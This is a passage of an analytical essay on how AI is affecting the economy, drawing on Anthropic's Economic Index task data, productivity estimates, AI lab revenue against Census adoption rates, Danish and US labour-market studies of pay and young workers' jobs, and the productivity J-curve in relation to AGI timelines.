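Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on what people do with its Claude models. For the January edition, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) took a random sample of a million conversations from its chat app, Claude.ai, and a million records from its API, through which businesses build Claude into their own software. Claude then matched each one to a task in O*NET, a US Labor Department database of the tasks in each occupation, and classified how the person was working with Claude. Anthropic calls it automation when someone delegates a task with little back-and-forth, or just passes on corrections as needed, and augmentation when they collaborate with Claude by working through a task together, learning from it or asking it to check their work.

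In November 2025, Claude classified 45% of chats as delegation and 52% as collaboration, while about three-quarters of API traffic was delegation. Delegation had overtaken collaboration in chats that August and then fallen back, another short-term change that could have been mistaken for a trend. How much people delegate also depends on the product. In the June edition, Anthropic found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

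Use is heavily concentrated in programming. Computer and mathematical tasks, which are mostly coding, made up 35% of chats in February 2026, though computer and mathematical occupations have about 4% of US jobs. The January edition gives two figures for these tasks' share of API traffic in November, 46% and 52%. Fixing software errors alone accounted for 6% of chats and 10% of API records.

Chats have become more varied. In the March edition, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) reported that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of chats in November to 19% in February. It attributed part of the drop to programmers moving from the chat app to Claude Code, which runs through the API. The top ten tasks made up 33% of API traffic, but this figure understates coding's share because Claude Code splits jobs into many small requests, which the classifier assigns to different tasks.

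The task labels are doubtful in other ways. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in the working paper behind Equitable Growth's article, compared chat data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft with a survey that asks workers which of their tasks they use AI for. The top ten tasks made up 46% to 61% of use in the chat data and 22% in the survey. (They appear to use broader task categories than Anthropic, which would explain why their chat figures are so much higher than its 24%.)

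The classifiers use the text of a conversation, usually without information about the user's job, so they tend to assign generic labels. They put more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations under editing documents, a listed task in occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. An accountant who gets Claude to fix a script may also count as a programmer. But the survey counts workers, so a programmer who runs agents all day counts the same as someone who asks one question a week. Revenue depends more on the volume of use than on the number of users, so the concentration in the chat data is still informative.

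### Success, time saved and productivity

Claude succeeded in 67% of chats and 49% of API records in November, by its own assessment. In the API data, its success rate was around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% on those that would take five hours or more. Users choose which tasks to give Claude, so these rates don't measure how well it would do on a random sample of work. The rates might not rise as models improve, because users may then choose harder tasks.

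Claude also estimated that the average task in a chat would take a person 3.1 hours alone and took 15 minutes with AI. That is a twelvefold speed-up, far beyond anything METR measured when it timed programmers. To turn such estimates into a forecast for the whole economy, Anthropic adds up the gains from each task:

$$G = \sum_i w_i \, s_i \, \ln\frac{H_i}{A_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of all wages that pays for task $i$, $H_i$ and $A_i$ are the times the task takes without and with AI, and $s_i$ is Claude's success rate on it. Suppose a task accounts for 0.5% of wages and AI cuts it from an hour to ten minutes. If AI always succeeds, the time saved adds 0.5% × ln 6, or 0.9%, to productivity. If AI succeeds half the time, the gain is 0.45%. Anthropic assumes the total gain arrives over ten years, along with extra investment.

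This method puts AI's contribution to annual US labour productivity growth at 1.8 percentage points if failures are ignored. Accounting for failures lowers the estimate to 1.2 points based on chats and 1.0 based on API traffic. These estimates fall further, to 0.8 and 0.6 points in one version, if the tasks within a job are hard to substitute for one another, because the tasks AI doesn't speed up become bottlenecks.

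I don't put much weight on the starting figure of 1.8 points. Anthropic counts only tasks that appear at least 200 times in its sample, and it chose 200 because that cut-off reproduced an earlier estimate. Counting every task that appears at least 15 times would give about 5 points. The calculation is more useful as a rough guide to diffusion, because it holds the models fixed at their November 2025 level. Even one extra point of growth a year would leave output per hour about 10% higher after a decade, without any further progress in AI.

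The Index has other limits. Anthropic is studying its own customers, and its API sample leaves out businesses that use Claude through other cloud providers. It publishes shares rather than totals, so although coding fell from 40% of chats in March 2025 to 34% in November, the amount of coding may still have grown several times over. The ratings of Claude's success are also produced by Claude. Anthropic checked them against a human researcher's ratings on a small set of transcripts, but a transcript doesn't show whether code broke a week later. Each API record is also a single exchange, which may come from the middle of a longer job.

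Shares of conversations are also not the same as shares of revenue. In the June edition, work conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens (the units of text that API customers pay for) as those matched to the worst-paid third. Revenue may therefore depend even more on a few kinds of well-paid work than the conversation counts suggest. The June edition seems to be the latest, since as of mid-November Anthropic had last updated the Index's dashboard on 26 June.

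### Adoption against revenue

The Census adoption rate rose about 1.4-fold between November 2025 and early October 2026, from 17.3% to 24.6%. In roughly the same period, from the start of 2026 to August, Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue run rate rose 3.5-fold. If all that revenue came from the firms that the Census Bureau counts as adopters, spending per adopter would have risen 2.5-fold (3.5/1.4), and would have contributed more to revenue growth than new customers did.

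The periods don't match, but correcting for that strengthens the result. Between New Year and August the Census rate rose from about 18% to about 23%, or 1.3-fold, which implies a 2.7-fold rise in spending per adopter. Other problems could weaken it:

- The revenue is worldwide and includes consumers' subscriptions, while the Census rate covers only US firms. If sales to consumers or abroad grew faster, American firms' spending per adopter rose by less.
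- A firm that went from free chatbots to a large contract was an adopter all along, but it is a new customer for the labs.
- A firm can say yes because it uses some other company's AI, which earns OpenAI and Anthropic nothing.

A firm's spending can also rise because more of its employees use AI, which is diffusion inside the firm. That probably explains only a little of the increase, since the share of workers using generative AI rose only from 41% to 45% in the six months to May 2026. Most of the increase must come from heavier use or higher spending by people and firms that already used AI.

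Better models are one likely cause, since agents that work for hours use far more tokens than a chatbot. Experience may be another. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 4 percentage points higher than newer users, after controlling for the task, the model and the country. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks. Both patterns could arise because people who get little from AI give up on it. But if people do learn to use AI more, that could sustain some of the growth You and Bye expect, even if models don't improve.

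Low adoption also leaves room for AI revenue to grow. If the Census adoption rate rose from 25% to 75% and each new adopter spent as much as the existing ones, revenue from American firms would triple even if models didn't improve. The real increase would probably be smaller, because the firms with the most to gain from AI have mostly adopted it already, and a typical late adopter's spending may be closer to that of Ramp's median customer than its top 1%. There may be more room for growth among existing adopters, most of whom spend very little.

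The concentration in coding also supports the objection that AI could earn a lot while excelling at only a few kinds of work. Coding agents could bring in several times today's revenue just by doing more of the work programmers already give them.

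## Whether AI has changed pay, hours and jobs: Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study

If AI makes people more productive, their pay, hours or job prospects may eventually change, and government records of these are more reliable than estimates of time saved. The most detailed evidence comes from Denmark, where the economists Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked workers' answers about AI chatbots to official earnings records. They found no measurable effect on pay or hours, which seems to support long AGI timelines.

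### How the study works

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in late 2023 and again in late 2024. Each time they invited 115,000 people through the digital mailbox that every Dane has, and about 25,000 gave complete answers. The respondents came from some 7,000 workplaces and 11 occupations with tasks that chatbots can speed up: accountants, customer support specialists, financial advisers, HR professionals, IT support specialists, journalists, legal professionals, marketers, office clerks, software developers and teachers. Data on each person's earnings, hours and occupation come from Statistics Denmark's monthly records, so only the information about AI use depends on survey answers.

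Denmark is a reasonable place to look for effects of AI on pay. Firms there can hire and fire cheaply, most of the workers in the study negotiate their pay every year, and Danes use chatbots about as much as Americans do.

Like He and colleagues' study of a software company, this one relies on difference-in-differences, here with chatbot users and non-users as the two groups. In this invented example, the figures are average monthly pay:

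| | November 2022 | June 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | $5,350 | $5,650 | $300 |
| Non-users | $5,000 | $5,300 | $300 |

Users already earned $350 a month more than non-users in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By June 2024, both groups' pay had risen $300, so the gap was unchanged and the estimated effect of chatbots is zero. Someone who looked only at June 2024 might wrongly credit chatbots with the $350. If users' pay had risen to $5,700 instead, the estimate would be $50.

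The key assumption is that without chatbots, both groups' pay would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that directly, but Humlum and Vestergaard could check whether the groups' pay was growing at the same rate before ChatGPT. Users' pay was already growing slightly faster, so the main estimates subtract that earlier trend, which could also remove part of a real effect that builds up gradually. They also compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with similar workers whose employers didn't, because an employer's policy depends less on a worker's own ambition or talent. This comparison showed no effect either.

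Difference-in-differences can't detect effects that are the same for users and non-users. If chatbots had held everyone's pay down by $100 a month in the example, both groups' pay would have risen by $300 instead of $400, and the estimate would still be zero. There is some evidence against a large effect of this kind. The 11 occupations' share of all Danish hours and earnings stayed steady at 20%, and over 99% of non-users said that chatbots hadn't affected their pay.

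### Small time savings and smaller raises

The 2025 version used pay records up to June 2024. Users earned about 7% more than similar non-users, but the whole gap predated ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects above 1% on earnings and hours. For individual occupations, they could generally rule out only effects above 6%. They found no effect among daily users, early adopters or people who said they saved more than an hour a day.

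One reason is that most users saved little time. They reported saving 25 minutes on days when they used a chatbot, but the typical user did so only every third or fourth day. The average saving was 2.8% of working hours, ranging from 0.6% among teachers whose schools didn't encourage chatbots to 6.8% among marketers whose employers did. Controlled experiments often find gains above 15%, but they mostly study jobs that suit chatbots best. The Danish figures are also self-reported, and developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

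The other reason is low pass-through. Pass-through is the share of a productivity gain that reaches workers as higher pay, and Humlum and Vestergaard estimate it at 3% to 7%. They asked people how much chatbots had changed their earnings and compared the answers with the time those people said they saved. They advise caution about the estimate because the pay records aren't precise enough to confirm it. Based on the records alone, pay could have risen by up to 1%. That is about 36% of the 2.8% time savings, so the records rule out only a pass-through higher than that.

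For a worker who costs $60,000 a year, saving 2.8% of hours is worth $1,680, assuming the worker uses that time equally well. A chatbot subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year, so the employer could pay seven times as much before the cost exceeded the value of the time saved. At the estimated pass-through, the worker's pay rises by about $50 to $120, or 0.1% to 0.2%. AI companies' revenue can therefore grow a great deal without a detectable change in pay.

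### The 2026 version

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) extended the pay records to December 2024. Their estimates for pay and hours were still centred on zero, but they could now rule out only effects above 2%. The limit is probably looser because the new version estimates a separate effect for each year after ChatGPT's release instead of one average, and it doesn't mean that an effect was emerging.

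The new version gives more attention to changes within jobs. About 17% of users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks because of them, compared with about 8% of users whose employers did not. Some of this work is a burden rather than a benefit. About a third of the new work consists of checking AI output or handling ethics and compliance, and many teachers reported now having to detect AI-written homework. Chatbots had created new work for one in ten teachers who had never used one.

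Users also changed occupation more often. By December 2024 the difference was equivalent to about four extra people in every hundred working full time in a new occupation. Users who switched tended to move into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. But people often change occupation to earn more, even without AI, and the 12-point figure doesn't compare users who switched with non-users who switched. Humlum and Vestergaard also acknowledge that people new to an occupation may simply find chatbots more useful.

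Humlum and Vestergaard's interpretation changed more than their results. In 2025 they wrote that the findings "challenge narratives of imminent labor market transformation". In 2026 they argued that a transformation is under way but hasn't reached pay or hours, because firms are absorbing AI by reorganising tasks. The longer pay records don't seem to have forced this change. An apparently intermediate version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* already included the 2% limit, the new tasks and the job moves, but still challenged "narratives of imminent disruption". Both interpretations fit the pay records equally well and differ mainly in whether to expect larger effects later.

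### Jobs for young workers

Evidence from the US looks worse for people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026; first released in August 2025) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

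The gap has widened, but by less than it appears from the headline figures. It was 15% in July 2025 on the current measure. Earlier versions reported 13% and then 16%, using a different measure.

Several patterns point to AI as a cause of the gap. The gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations. It is also concentrated in occupations where, according to Anthropic's Economic Index, people mostly delegate tasks to Claude rather than work through them with it.

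Other results make AI a less certain cause. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Accounting for education makes the most difference. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 points after an adjustment for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. Either something else has hurt the graduate job market, or AI is doing the most damage in the jobs that graduates enter. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, adds that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices.

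Early-career employment also fell in several of the exposed Danish occupations, including software development, customer support, law and marketing. But Humlum and Vestergaard found that young workers' share of jobs fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. They calculated that adoption could explain less than a quarter of the overall fall in young workers' share by December 2024, at most 0.14 of about 0.6 percentage points.

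This is good evidence that firms weren't replacing junior staff with the chatbots they had adopted, but AI could have reduced hiring in other ways. A firm might stop recruiting juniors because it expects AI to do their work in a few years, whether or not it uses AI now. Or a firm without chatbots might lose clients to one that has them and hire less as a result. Either would lower employment at non-adopters and so hide an effect of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard reply that adopters should affect their competitors only by growing or shrinking, and the adopters did neither. This answers the point about lost clients but not the one about expectations, and they accept that firms freezing hiring in anticipation of AI could be part of the explanation. The US gap has also widened since the Danish records ended.

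Other studies are more reassuring about workers in general. Chen, Kane and colleagues (*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, 2025) compared whole occupations instead of comparing users with non-users, which can pick up effects on non-users in exposed jobs. They found that earnings in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (*AI adoption, productivity and employment*, 2026) found that adopting AI raised labour productivity at European firms by 4% without reducing employment. Neither result rules out losses among the youngest workers, who make up less than 10% of ADP's sample.

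### Firms' results and national productivity

In the survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues, which ran from November 2025 to January 2026, 89% said AI hadn't changed labour productivity at their firms over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it hadn't changed employment. The employment result agrees with the Census Bureau's finding that few firms had changed their headcount because of AI. But the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three years and reduce employment by 0.7%.

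Such expectations have been unreliable. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the consulting firm McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June. A year earlier, 32% of respondents had expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but only 14% in this survey said it had. Even so, 39% expected cuts in the coming year.

In the same survey, 80% of respondents who use AI in their jobs said it made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. People may overrate their own gains. Competition could also force firms to pass real gains on to customers through lower prices, leaving profits unchanged. Yet 60% expected their organisations to spend more on AI over the next year, so AI revenue can grow for a while because firms hope for gains they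 haven't seen. Some AI spending also replaces spending on software, since 32% said their organisations had decided against buying some software because coding agents could build it.

Growth in national productivity is also modest. US output per hour grew by 2.2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But gains as small as those in Denmark would be hard to find in national statistics. If 45% of American workers use generative AI and each saves 2.8% of their hours, together they save about 1.3% of all hours. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, that adds less than 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

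### The productivity J-curve

Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that their results fit the productivity J-curve, an idea from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Firms often have to train people and redesign work before they benefit from a new technology, and official statistics mostly don't count that effort as output. Measured productivity therefore stagnates or dips at first and rises later.

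Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. It takes five of them off production to redesign its processes, so output falls to 95 and measured productivity falls by 5%. The next year the five return to production and the new processes make all 100 workers 10% more productive, so output rises to 110. Measured productivity has risen by 16% from its low point, although the real improvement is 10%.

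Some evidence fits this account. About a quarter of the new AI-related tasks in Denmark involve building chatbots into workflows. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the organisations that profited most from AI had fundamentally redesigned some of their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. But firms that profit from AI also have more reason to reorganise around it. And the Danish study can't test the J-curve directly, because its data on firms' finances end in 2022.

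The J-curve is hard to refute without a date for the upturn, since a lack of gains can always mean that firms are still investing. It would look wrong if the firms that reorganised first still produced no more per worker several years later, once they were spending little on training and redesign. McKinsey's results are a faint sign of this. The share of organisations using AI at scale rose from 38% to 44% in a year, while the share making large profits from it stayed at about 6%, but a year is probably too short to tell. Large gains at firms that had changed nothing would also count against the J-curve, because they would show that reorganisation wasn't necessary.

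If the J-curve is right, productivity and AI revenue could both surge in a few years because firms have learned to use models like today's. A surge caused by this kind of diffusion would be weak evidence of how close AGI is.

### From small effects to long timelines

The argument for long timelines is that AI close to human level would already be changing pay and employment. The Danish records are a poor test of this because they end in December 2024, about a year before coding agents became much more useful. They mostly show what happened when people used a chatbot once or twice a week.

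Humlum and Vestergaard would also almost certainly have found no effect in 2024 whether AGI was five years away or twenty, so the likelihood ratio between those two timelines is close to 1. Users saved 2.8% of their hours, and 3% to 7% of that saving passed through to pay, which implies a pay rise of 0.1% to 0.2%. That is about a tenth of the smallest effect that the 2026 version could rule out. At a pass-through of 5%, users would have had to save 40% of their hours for their pay to rise by 2%.

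Humlum and Vestergaard's result is more useful against the argument that fast revenue growth is a sign AGI is near. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue run rate tripled during 2024, while chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours in the occupations where effects should have appeared first. Revenue could evidently triple without the AI being able to replace the people using it.

The US payroll records are a better test of recent AI because they run to June 2026. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had grown by about 4% since November 2022, compared with 6% across ADP's sample. That is strong evidence that firms weren't yet replacing workers with AI on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about 2030, for the same reason that Patel's argument from low revenue is weak, because the effects may stay small until AI can do whole jobs. Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted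 in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. An 11% fall among young workers in exposed occupations is far short of that, but the five years don't end until 2030.
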